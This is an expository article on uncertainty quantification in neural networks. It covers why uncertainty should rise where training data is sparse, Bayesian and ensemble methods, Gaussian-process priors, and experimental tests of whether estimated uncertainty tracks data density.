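# Neural-network uncertainty where training data is sparse, and its use under distribution shift

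## What does it mean for a network's uncertainty to grow where data is sparse?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to estimate how wrong a model might be on each prediction. A neural network that classifies images outputs a probability for each class it learned, which resembles such an estimate. These probabilities add up to one for any image of the right format, even an image that belongs to none of the classes.

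*Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* is a validation study of a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into three diagnoses, for use in an emergency department. According to the paper, the network would still assign a drug eruption or a deep vein thrombosis to one of those three categories. The test images included no such conditions, so the study could not show what probabilities the network would give them. It did record one error at a probability of 1.00, on an image of a condition the network was trained on, and no confidence threshold in the study caught it.

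A doctor who sees 95% confidence next to a wrong diagnosis has little reason to look again, whereas a network that reports high uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) argue in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Ideally, the network's confidence would drop on the thrombosis photograph, because its training data contained nothing like it. Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, state the general requirement that uncertainty due to the model should be low where training points are dense and should rise where they are sparse. Whether real networks meet this requirement is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

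### Two kinds of uncertainty

The requirement that uncertainty grow where data is sparse applies only to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a training set of 100 dogs and one cat. A network trained on it misses many cats, and adding more cat photographs fixes this. The example for aleatoric uncertainty is measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings vary slightly and the thousandth is as noisy as the first.

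Aleatoric uncertainty can be highest where data is most plentiful. If two classes overlap, thousands of examples from the overlap will only show more clearly that both classes are equally likely there. High total uncertainty therefore does not by itself indicate missing data.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the choice of model and inputs, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. Suppose two tumours look identical in photographs but differ in a blood test. If a network receives only photographs, its uncertainty between them is aleatoric. If it also receives the blood test, that uncertainty becomes epistemic, because training data can resolve it.

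### Shifts and unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a system's training data and that of the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer does not. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a change from handwritten to typed characters. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes absent from training. Their example is an airplane shown to a network trained only to recognize cats and dogs, so any class it picks is wrong.

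Shifts that look mild to a person can substantially reduce a network's accuracy. In *NeuroPlast*, a study of a component for medical image networks, a skin-cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna correctly classified 81.7% of cases from the same collection and 65.2% of cases from Barcelona. The share of melanomas it found fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. This is only roughly a covariate shift, because the two collections may also differ in how common each diagnosis is or in how doctors assigned the labels, and either difference would change the relation between image and answer. One system can also face both kinds of shift. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tests a four-class network on images from other devices and, separately, on diagnoses outside its four classes.

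An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. Near OOD inputs resemble the training classes, and far OOD inputs do not. Whether an input is OOD depends on where it comes from, not on how rare it is. As Li and colleagues point out, an unusual image may lie in a sparse part of the training distribution without any shift having occurred. Conversely, if a hospital's patients become older on average, the distribution has shifted, yet each older patient may closely resemble many in the training set. Uncertainty that tracked data density perfectly would be high for the rare image and low for the older patients.

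### Calibration on familiar data

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is an average over a collection of inputs, normally held-out data from the same source as the training data, and it doesn't constrain the network's confidence on inputs from other sources. For example, a classifier that ignores the image and always returns the class frequencies of the training set is perfectly calibrated on data from the same source, but it is equally uncertain about a typical training image and an image unlike any in the training set.

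Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence, has a milder form of the same problem. It divides the network's raw output scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar data, and applies that number to every later input, whether or not the input resembles the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration error grew under several uncertainty methods as they corrupted test images more severely. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat calibration on familiar data as a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

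### Where the competing predictions come from

Most estimates of epistemic uncertainty need more than one prediction for the same input. The Bayesian neural network gives the cleanest account of where these might come from. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrives, and uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a posterior, the distribution that takes the training data into account. It then predicts by averaging over the posterior:

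p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the answer, w the weights and D the training data. If several settings of the weights all fit D well but disagree at x, the averaged prediction reflects that disagreement. Regression with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions, has an exact solution. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network of any useful size, so practitioners approximate it.

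Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Radford Neal applied to neural networks in 1995, samples a network's weights by simulating a particle that rolls over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. The samples would be exact with unlimited computing time. HMC needs so much computation that it is used mostly in research, as a near-exact reference for judging less demanding methods.

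Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, adjusting the means and variances to make the approximation as close as possible. This doubles the number of parameters and cannot capture correlations between weights.

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and measures how sharply the training loss curves around its weights. It then centers a Gaussian on those weights, wide in directions where the loss hardly changes and narrow where it climbs steeply. Practical versions mostly do this only for the last layer, which leaves out uncertainty about the features, the internal representation that feeds that layer.

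Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. They showed that this amounts to a form of variational inference. The method is popular largely because it adds no computation to training.

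A deep ensemble, introduced by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, consists of several networks, typically five, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The disagreement between their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. No term in the training loss rewards disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, so any disagreement there is a by-product of the random starts. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the method's good performance to these starts, which lead the networks to quite different solutions, while mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout explore only the area around a single solution.

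### Measuring the disagreement

For regression, where the answer is a number, the standard measure is variance. Let each network i predict a mean μᵢ and a noise variance σᵢ². Then

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

In an ensemble, the average noise variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict means of 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5.

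For classification, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. For a set of models, total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies of their individual predictions. Subtracting aleatoric from total uncertainty gives the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

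Suppose two models give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both models instead predict 0.5, the average and the total are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is now 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell the two cases apart.

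| Probability of class A | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Many models, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The last row shows that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among its known defects. If an even spread of models over all possible probabilities represents complete ignorance, its mutual information is about half that of two models that lean hard in opposite directions.

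*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the epistemic part cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of models, whichever is smaller. Five networks choosing among 1,000 classes can therefore register at most 2.3 bits of disagreement, although the total entropy could reach almost 10 bits. The measure is still the default, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) lists its wide use and practical success among the reasons for keeping it.

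Many experiments use total entropy directly, without the subtraction. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on pictures of clothing. A random garment had higher entropy than a random digit about 97% of the time. This quantity is called the AUROC. Another score, FPR@95, is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that are accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Even on this test, which is about as easy as any in the field, some garments received very low entropy and some malformed digits received high entropy.

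### Four senses of "little data"

"Where data is sparse" can mean several things. For example, a regression problem with one input might have many training points between 1 and 3, few between 3 and 4, none between 4 and 7, and many between 7 and 9. An input of 50 is far outside all the data. An input of 5.5 falls in a gap between groups of points, much as a breed of dog missing from a training set might fall between breeds that are in it. An input of 3.5 lies in a thinly sampled region, like a single cat in a training set of dogs. If the entire training set contains ten points instead of ten thousand, data is scarce even at 2.

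The cases of 50, 5.5 and 3.5 involve comparing different places under a fixed training set, but the small training set requires comparing the same place under two training sets.

A method can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. As a crude example, suppose the uncertainty score is the distance from the average training input, and that average is about 5. The score is very large at 50, as it should be, but it is almost zero in the middle of the gap, lower in the thin region than in the dense one next to it, and barely changes when the training set grows a thousandfold.

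Real methods also respond unevenly to more data. In experiments from 2021 that the lecture notes reproduce, Valdenegro-Toro varied the size of the training set for several methods. With more data, Monte Carlo dropout became less uncertain on a two-class problem, but its uncertainty hardly changed when fitting a noisy sine curve. The deep ensemble improved clearly on both tasks. Christensen and colleagues later found that the epistemic share of an ensemble's total uncertainty also falls as its networks get larger, even when the training data is unchanged.

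A deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty can also stay low where data is sparse. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on a synthetic curve that oscillates rapidly at the left end of its range and is smooth at the right, with only about 18% of the points in the left two fifths. Regularization, the pressure towards simple functions during training, kept the ensemble from recovering the oscillations. Its epistemic estimate stayed low there because variance between networks does not reflect an error they share. The aleatoric estimate rose instead, although the true noise in that region was close to zero.

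## Would perfect Bayesian inference make uncertainty grow away from the data?

An ensemble may stay confident where a curve is thinly sampled because five networks only crudely approximate the full posterior. A better approximation might then be more uncertain there. But the exact posterior might be just as confident as the ensemble, in which case more computing power would not help.

Many researchers expect exact Bayesian inference to give higher uncertainty where data is sparse. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), an evaluation of uncertainty estimates for binary classifiers, reports that many people regard nonparametric Bayesian inference, which works on functions directly, as the "gold standard", partly because its uncertainty tends to rise in these regions. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) presents the Bayesian approach as a principled remedy for networks that are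 overconfident there. Whether uncertainty rises as expected depends on the prior, which is easiest to see with Gaussian processes.

### One formula, two priors

A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian. The modeller specifies it mainly through a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. If that covariance is high, an observation at x says a lot about x′. After observations at training inputs X with noise variance σₙ², the variance of the function at a new input x\* is

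k(x\*, x\*) − k(x\*, X) [K(X, X) + σₙ² I]⁻¹ k(X, x\*)

The first term is the prior variance at x\*. The second is how much the data reduces that variance. In it, K(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The observed answers do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance at x\* depends only on where the observations lie.

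The running example in the chapter *Regression* of the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), is the squared-exponential kernel, also called the RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. With a length scale and prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single observation at 0, the variance at x is 1 − exp(−x²)/1.01. It is 0.0099 at the observation, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and almost 1, the prior value, at a distance of 3.

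A different prior makes the function a straight line through the origin, f = wx, where the slope w has a variance of 1. This is also a Gaussian process, with kernel xx′. One observation at x = 1, with the same noise, cuts the variance of the slope to 0.0099, so the variance of f is 0.0099x².

| Input x | Squared exponential, observed at 0 | Line through the origin, observed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0 |
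| 1 | 0.64 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | almost 1 | 0.089 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.99 |

The line has no uncertainty at x = 0, where there is no data, because every line the prior allows has the same value there. Its variance of 0.99 at x = 10 reflects distance from the origin, not distance from the data, although it can look like proper caution about a distant input. If the single observation is at x = 10 instead, the variance at x = 1, nine units away, is a hundredth of the variance at the observation.

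Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly. Certainty at 0 is justified if the true function is a line through the origin; otherwise, the prior is wrong.

Even the squared-exponential kernel makes uncertainty grow away from the data only with a suitable length scale. With observations at 0 and 4 and a length scale of 1, the variance halfway between them is 0.96. With a length scale of 10, it is 0.006, slightly lower than the 0.009 at the observations, because both observations inform the estimate at the midpoint.

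### Very wide networks are Gaussian processes

A neural network's architecture and the prior on its weights together imply a kernel, though few people choose one deliberately. Radford Neal showed this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks.

With one hidden layer of N units, the output is a bias plus a sum of N terms, each a random weight times the activation of one unit. The prior makes the weights independent, with mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/N, so that the sum neither explodes nor vanishes as N grows. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs then approach a joint Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. In a deeper network the argument repeats layer by layer, and each layer's kernel follows from the one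 before:

k_new(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(f(x)) φ(f(x′))]

Here φ is the activation function, f is a random function from the previous layer's Gaussian process, and σ_b² and σ_w² set the prior variances of the biases and weights. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) extended the result to feedforward and recurrent networks of any architecture.

These results are about the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior also converges to the Gaussian process posterior as the network gets wider. For regression, the variance formula above therefore gives the uncertainty of perfect Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network.

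Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With one hidden layer and no biases, its kernel is proportional to

|x| |x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where |x| is the length, or norm, of the input vector and θ is the angle between the two inputs. The distance between them has no separate role. The inputs (1, 0) and (10, 0) are nine units apart, but they point in the same direction, so their function values are perfectly correlated. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.4 units apart and have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32.

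Along any ray from the origin, such a network is exactly the straight-line model of the previous example, so one observation on the ray fixes the slope and therefore the function at any distance. With biases, this no longer holds exactly, because they act like an extra input with a constant value, but the prior variance still grows with the norm of the input.

### Exact inference on two clusters

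D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, used the correspondence to ask whether the exact posterior is good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. They begin with a thought experiment in which only two functions are possible, g and h, which differ at every input, and the data comes from g on a limited range. Enough data from that range rules out h, so the posterior becomes certain of g everywhere, even far from the data. Given the premise, this certainty is correct. Unfamiliar inputs raise epistemic uncertainty only if functions that fit the data still disagree about them.

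Neural networks can represent a huge variety of functions, but how much disagreement remains away from the data depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning tested this with 20 training points drawn from two round clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression, which allowed exact inference, and compared the kernels of several infinitely wide architectures. All fitted the task well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

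With the squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation was low at the two clusters and high everywhere else. With a two-layer ReLU network, it did not show this pattern. Part of the reason is that the prior variance is already lower between the clusters than at their centres. With the experiment's weight and bias variances, both equal to 1, the kernel for a single hidden ReLU layer gives a prior variance of 1.5 at the origin, which lies in the empty space between the clusters, and 3.5 at the centre of each cluster.

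Two less common architectures did much better. A network with cosine activations produced almost the same plot as the squared exponential kernel. An RBF network, whose hidden units respond to the distance between the input and a centre, did too, except that its uncertainty decreased towards the edges because its prior variance shrinks there.

D'Angelo and Henning explain the success of the squared exponential kernel by comparing it with kernel density estimation, which estimates how common an input is by placing a small bump on every training point and summing the bumps. The variance formula subtracts a similar quantity from a constant, so the variance is loosely a constant minus the data density. The comparison requires a constant prior variance and a kernel that decreases with distance, and the ReLU kernel has neither property.

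They then ran HMC on finite networks of each type. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite-width version. Sampling errors are unlikely to reproduce an exact calculation by accident, so poor inference probably doesn't explain the ReLU result. On a second dataset, two concentric rings, only the squared-exponential kernel and the RBF network gave uncertainty that could flag both the empty centre and the space between the rings.

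Later evidence from HMC alone is more ambiguous. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) trained networks on the middle of an oscillating curve and tested them on either side. A ReLU network with 200 hidden units showed none of the expected rise in uncertainty, and the HMC intervals in wide networks contained the true curve almost nowhere. But the sampler may have explored the posterior badly, as they suggest for similar overconfidence in an earlier experiment, so we can't tell from this result whether the overconfidence comes from exact Bayesian inference or from HMC's approximation of it.

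### From the plane to images

The advantage of the squared exponential did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning fitted Gaussian processes to pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair, and used the standard deviation to tell images of clothing from digits. The AUROC was 0.995 for a one-layer ReLU kernel and between 0.89 and 0.99 for the squared exponential, depending on its length scale. When the unfamiliar images were other digits, the AUROC was 0.88 for the ReLU kernel and between 0.85 and 0.89 for the squared exponential.

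They attribute this to Euclidean distance between pixels being a poor measure of similarity. Some garment images lie closer to the training digits than some test digits do, so no length scale can give those garments high uncertainty and those digits low uncertainty. The ReLU kernel scored well, but that doesn't prove its uncertainty follows the data. When they searched flat slices through the space of images for the points where its uncertainty was lowest, those points barely resembled digits.

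In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) report a result more favourable to Bayesian inference. They sampled the posterior of the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide convolutional network, and compared it with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes, average confidence was 0.46 for the Gaussian process and 0.72 for the trained network. They conclude that ordinary training, rather than the prior, is partly responsible for poor calibration.

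A detector needs confidence to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, however, and the Gaussian process was less confident than the trained network on both. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the calibration error, so the published figures imply that average confidence on familiar images was between 0.58 and 0.64 for the Gaussian process and at most 0.86 for the trained network. On house numbers, average confidence was therefore 0.12 to 0.18 lower for the Gaussian process and at most 0.14 lower for the trained network. Because these ranges overlap, the figures do not clearly show that the Gaussian process was more sensitive to unfamiliar images.

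### Generalizing well against being uncertain

D'Angelo and Henning argue that choosing a prior because it gives high uncertainty away from the data can make predictions worse. They drew 35 points from a noisy sine curve and fitted two Gaussian processes, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel, which encodes the fact that the curve repeats. The squared error on held-out points was 0.029 with the squared-exponential kernel and 0.014 with the periodic kernel. The periodic kernel also had the higher marginal likelihood, the usual Bayesian criterion for choosing between models.

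But a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel treats inputs a full period apart as the same input. Its predictive variance a thousand periods away equals its variance at the matching point among the data, so the variance doesn't show that an input is far from the data.

They support the argument with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on a model's error on new data from the same source as the training data. The bound is tighter when the training error is low and the posterior stays close to the prior. Prior knowledge helps with both by excluding functions in advance. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs instead requires a broad prior, with many functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

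The example shows only that the two aims can conflict. The periodic kernel gives low uncertainty far from the data only because it builds in the assumption that the pattern continues forever. Multiplying it by a squared exponential kernel with a long length scale would keep most of the periodicity near the data and let uncertainty rise further out. D'Angelo and Henning note that modellers usually encode such knowledge without regard to where the data lies. The modeller would still have to choose how quickly the pattern should fade, and data from inside the observed range provides little evidence about that.

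### Changing the prior

A Bayesian would reply that a bad prior is a reason to use a better one. This is hard for neural networks because the prior is over weights, and nobody has useful opinions about individual weights. D'Angelo and Henning ran the same small network under two standard-looking priors, one that scales the weight variance with layer width and one that doesn't. The network fitted the data under both priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was vastly different.

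Several methods therefore let the modeller state the prior in terms of functions:

- *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) asks for uncertain outputs on perturbed inputs near the boundary of the training data, in the hope that the uncertainty will spread outwards from there.
- *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) fits the posterior against a prior on functions, and obtains high uncertainty far from the data in low-dimensional examples.
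- Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, adjust the activation function until a network with one wide hidden layer matches the prior that the modeller wants.

D'Angelo and Henning found that the methods available in 2021 all needed a set of inputs on which to enforce the desired behaviour. They illustrate this limit with the ridgelet prior, a prior over weights designed to make a network imitate a given Gaussian process. A network with 3,000 hidden units behaved as intended inside the chosen region but not outside it. Covering every region where an unfamiliar input might fall is hard in one dimension and hopeless for images, and they compare it to training on out-of-distribution examples. The cosine network avoids this limit because its behaviour comes from its architecture, but it still relies on a distance that means little for pixels.

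Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, learn the prior from a collection of related datasets. They adjust the means and covariances of a Gaussian prior on the weights until networks drawn from it resemble the functions behind those datasets. For synthetic heartbeat traces, sawtooth curves and step functions, the samples were almost indistinguishable from the true functions, and the uncertainty rose away from the observations. In a test on European rainfall, they withheld all Swiss observations, and the uncertainty was higher in Switzerland.

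In Rochussen and Fortuin's experiments, better priors almost always improved predictions, but inference methods still differed considerably under the same good prior. A better prior therefore doesn't fix a poor approximation. The method also needs many related datasets. When there is only one dataset, as is usual, they say the choice of prior remains unsolved.

Two papers from October 2026 move the prior again, from the network to the data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* argues that priors on weights cannot distinguish regions full of training data from empty ones. This is too strong as a general claim, because the cosine networks had a prior on weights and made the distinction well in two dimensions.

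The alternative is to model uncertainty about the distribution that produced the data, as *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) does for reinforcement learning. A Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions, combines the observed data with a base distribution that the modeller picks, and each draw from it yields a differently trained network. Where there are no observations, the draws depend only on the base distribution, so the networks will disagree there if the base distribution supplies varied answers. Whether it does is again the modeller's choice, made before seeing any data.

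## How can one test whether uncertainty follows data density?

The effect of a prior or an approximation on a network's uncertainty is hard to predict, so researchers usually test it by creating a region with little data and measuring the uncertainty there. They start with synthetic data because they can work out how uncertain a good method should be on it.

### Plots with a known answer

With one or two input dimensions, one can plot the uncertainty over the input space and mark the training points. The data should include a gap and a thinly sampled region, and the plot should extend well past the data on every side. One can then compare the result with a reference, a Gaussian process with exact inference on the same points. If the Gaussian process uses the network's own prior, the comparison also shows whether a failure comes from the prior or from the approximation.

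In 2025, *Calibrated and uncertain?* applied this approach to six algorithms. The data were points in the plane from two classes, which overlapped so much that even a perfect classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. Both classes came from known distributions, so the true class probability was known at every point. The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points, nearly all of them within 60 units of the centre. One OOD test set lay 80 to 120 units from the centre and another 700 to 1,000. The paper measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted class probability.

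| Algorithm | Where the uncertainty comes from | Uncertainty on OOD points |
|---|---|---|
| Network ensemble | Disagreement between 20 networks | Near zero, apart from one very noisy result |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | The same, with each network pushed towards one class | Near zero |
| Evidential deep learning | One network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities | Mostly near zero; on one near OOD set it rose with more training data |
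| Monte Carlo dropout | 200 runs with different units off | Near zero |
| Gaussian process | Posterior over functions | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture model | Posterior over the joint distribution of inputs and classes | High |

All four network methods used ReLU activations. On OOD points they usually gave one class a probability close to 1, while the Gaussian process stayed at about 0.5. Near the bulk of the data all six methods were reasonably well calibrated, so checking calibration there would not have revealed the difference. Ensembles of 5 to 50 networks gave much the same result. Some training settings produced more OOD uncertainty, but mostly in networks that classified familiar points worse. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which levels off for large inputs, sometimes raised the uncertainty without worsening classification, but not consistently across datasets and training-set sizes.

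The two methods that succeeded also had problems. As the training set grew, the mixture model's OOD probabilities drifted from 0.5 towards 1, possibly because of numerical errors. In an extra test with two identical classes, the Gaussian process had almost no uncertainty anywhere, because automatic kernel fitting had shrunk the prior variance towards zero.

On one of the two main datasets, the networks' probabilities in the tail of the data matched the true ones almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process was too cautious. A test based on error alone would have favoured the networks, even though there was hardly any data in the tail to justify their certainty.

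Three small datasets are too few to show how these methods behave in general, and the study warns against generalizing. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in which the correct uncertainty is known. The test kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as concrete and wine, but replaced the outputs with noisy values of a function drawn from a known prior. Conditioning that prior on the training sample gives the correct epistemic uncertainty at each input. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between the estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

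### Emptying a region

Real data comes without a reference posterior, but one can still create a sparse region by removing the training examples in a chosen band of inputs. One then retrains the model and compares its uncertainty on held-out inputs inside and outside the band. Gap splits of standard datasets work this way.

The comparison needs two controls. Uncertainty inside the band may have been higher all along, for example because the labels there are noisy, so one also needs a network trained with the band included. The quantity of interest is then

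(inside − outside, band removed) − (inside − outside, band included)

The other control is to replace the removed examples with extra ones from elsewhere, so that the total amount of data stays the same. Wizgall and colleagues do this by sorting the inputs into five shells by their distance from the average input. One training set covers all five shells equally, and another of the same size leaves out the outermost.

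### Returning the data

If missing data caused the extra uncertainty, putting data back should remove it. One can test this by retraining from scratch with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples in the band while keeping the rest of the training set fixed, unlike tests that vary the total amount of data. The length of training also needs care, because a network can underfit a small dataset if it makes too few passes over it. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) used proportionally more passes for smaller subsets to prevent this.

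In an invented example, a chemical plant uses ten networks to predict from temperature, pressure and catalyst whether a batch will pass inspection. An engineer removes from the training data all batches made between 60 and 70 °C, where a side reaction reverses the usual effect of the catalyst. The test batches from this band have carefully verified results. Outside the band, the error is 6% and the epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, is 0.03 bits at every step. The table shows three possible test results inside the band.

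| Outcome (invented data) | Examples returned | Epistemic (bits) | Total (bits) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 38% |
| | 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 27% |
| | 100 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 11% |
| | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Plateau | 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 38% |
| | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 27% |
| | 100 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 11% |
| | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 6% |
| False pass (noisy labels) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 38% |
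| | 10 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 44% |
| | 100 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 49% |
| | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the passing case, epistemic uncertainty and error fall together until both reach their levels outside the band. Total uncertainty stops falling at 0.29 bits, as it should, because some batches fail for reasons that can't be predicted from the inputs.

After ten examples, epistemic uncertainty plateaus almost at its level outside the band, although the error is still 27%. The ten examples have pulled all the networks towards the same wrong rule, so the networks no longer disagree. Anyone who looked only at the epistemic column would stop collecting data far too early. The plateau would be correct if the error had also levelled off at 6% after ten examples.

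In the false pass, a faulty sensor has labelled the returned batches at random, with each label equally likely. If training stops before the networks memorize individual labels, they all predict 0.5. Because their predictions agree, the mutual information falls to almost zero. The epistemic column looks much like the one in the pass, but the error rises to 50% and total uncertainty to its maximum of 1 bit.

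De Jong and colleagues saw something similar when they shuffled a growing share of the training labels in CIFAR-10. The mutual information stayed roughly level at first and fell once all the labels were random. They point out that this is partly built into the measure, because total entropy has a fixed maximum, and when the aleatoric part reaches it, nothing is left for the epistemic part.

Low epistemic uncertainty is wrong here because properly labelled batches would reduce the error to 6%. It would be correct if batches in the band truly passed or failed at random. The training labels alone are not enough to tell which is the case, so the test set needs verified or repeated labels.

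### Distance from the data, and actual error

Emptying a band of training data tests one region at a time. To cover the whole input space, one can compute the rank correlation between the distance of held-out inputs from the training data and the model's uncertainty on them. A value of 1 means that sorting the inputs by distance and by uncertainty gives the same order, and 0 means no relation between the two orders. The average distance to, say, the ten nearest training examples is a reasonable measure of distance, because it is large in gaps within the data as well as far outside it.

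A high correlation between uncertainty and data sparsity can still be misleading. With the straight-line prior, uncertainty grew with distance from the origin regardless of where the data lay, and a test set full of remote inputs would still produce a high correlation. Computing the correlation separately for remote inputs, gaps and sparse regions is safer.

Distance from the training data also doesn't capture some kinds of unfamiliarity. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. Distance alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98, and most methods did nearly as well. They then restricted the comparison to red and white wines at equal distances. The red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, but the best method, an ensemble, reached only 0.67. The two methods that tracked the correct uncertainty best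 in the main benchmark scored 0.55 and 0.53, close to chance.

The last test compares uncertainty with actual error. But that error includes noise, which epistemic uncertainty should not include. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the regret, which is the network's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. Estimating the regret requires several labels for each input, as in CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images.

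Even a perfect estimate of the regret would not follow the data density. Paplhám and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that has a rapidly oscillating region, a region with few training points and a noisy region. The regret is high where the predictor is wrong, which is mostly outside the sparse region. An uncertainty estimate can therefore track error well and density poorly, or the reverse, so both results are worth reporting.

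### Choices that change the result

For images, researchers often measure distance between features rather than between pixels. If the features come from the network being tested, the test is partly circular. The trained network can give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as familiar ones, which makes both the distance and the uncertainty low. Uncertainty then still correlates with distance, even though the network has failed to recognize the input as unfamiliar. Using features from a separately trained network reduces this risk, though that network may also miss some differences between inputs.

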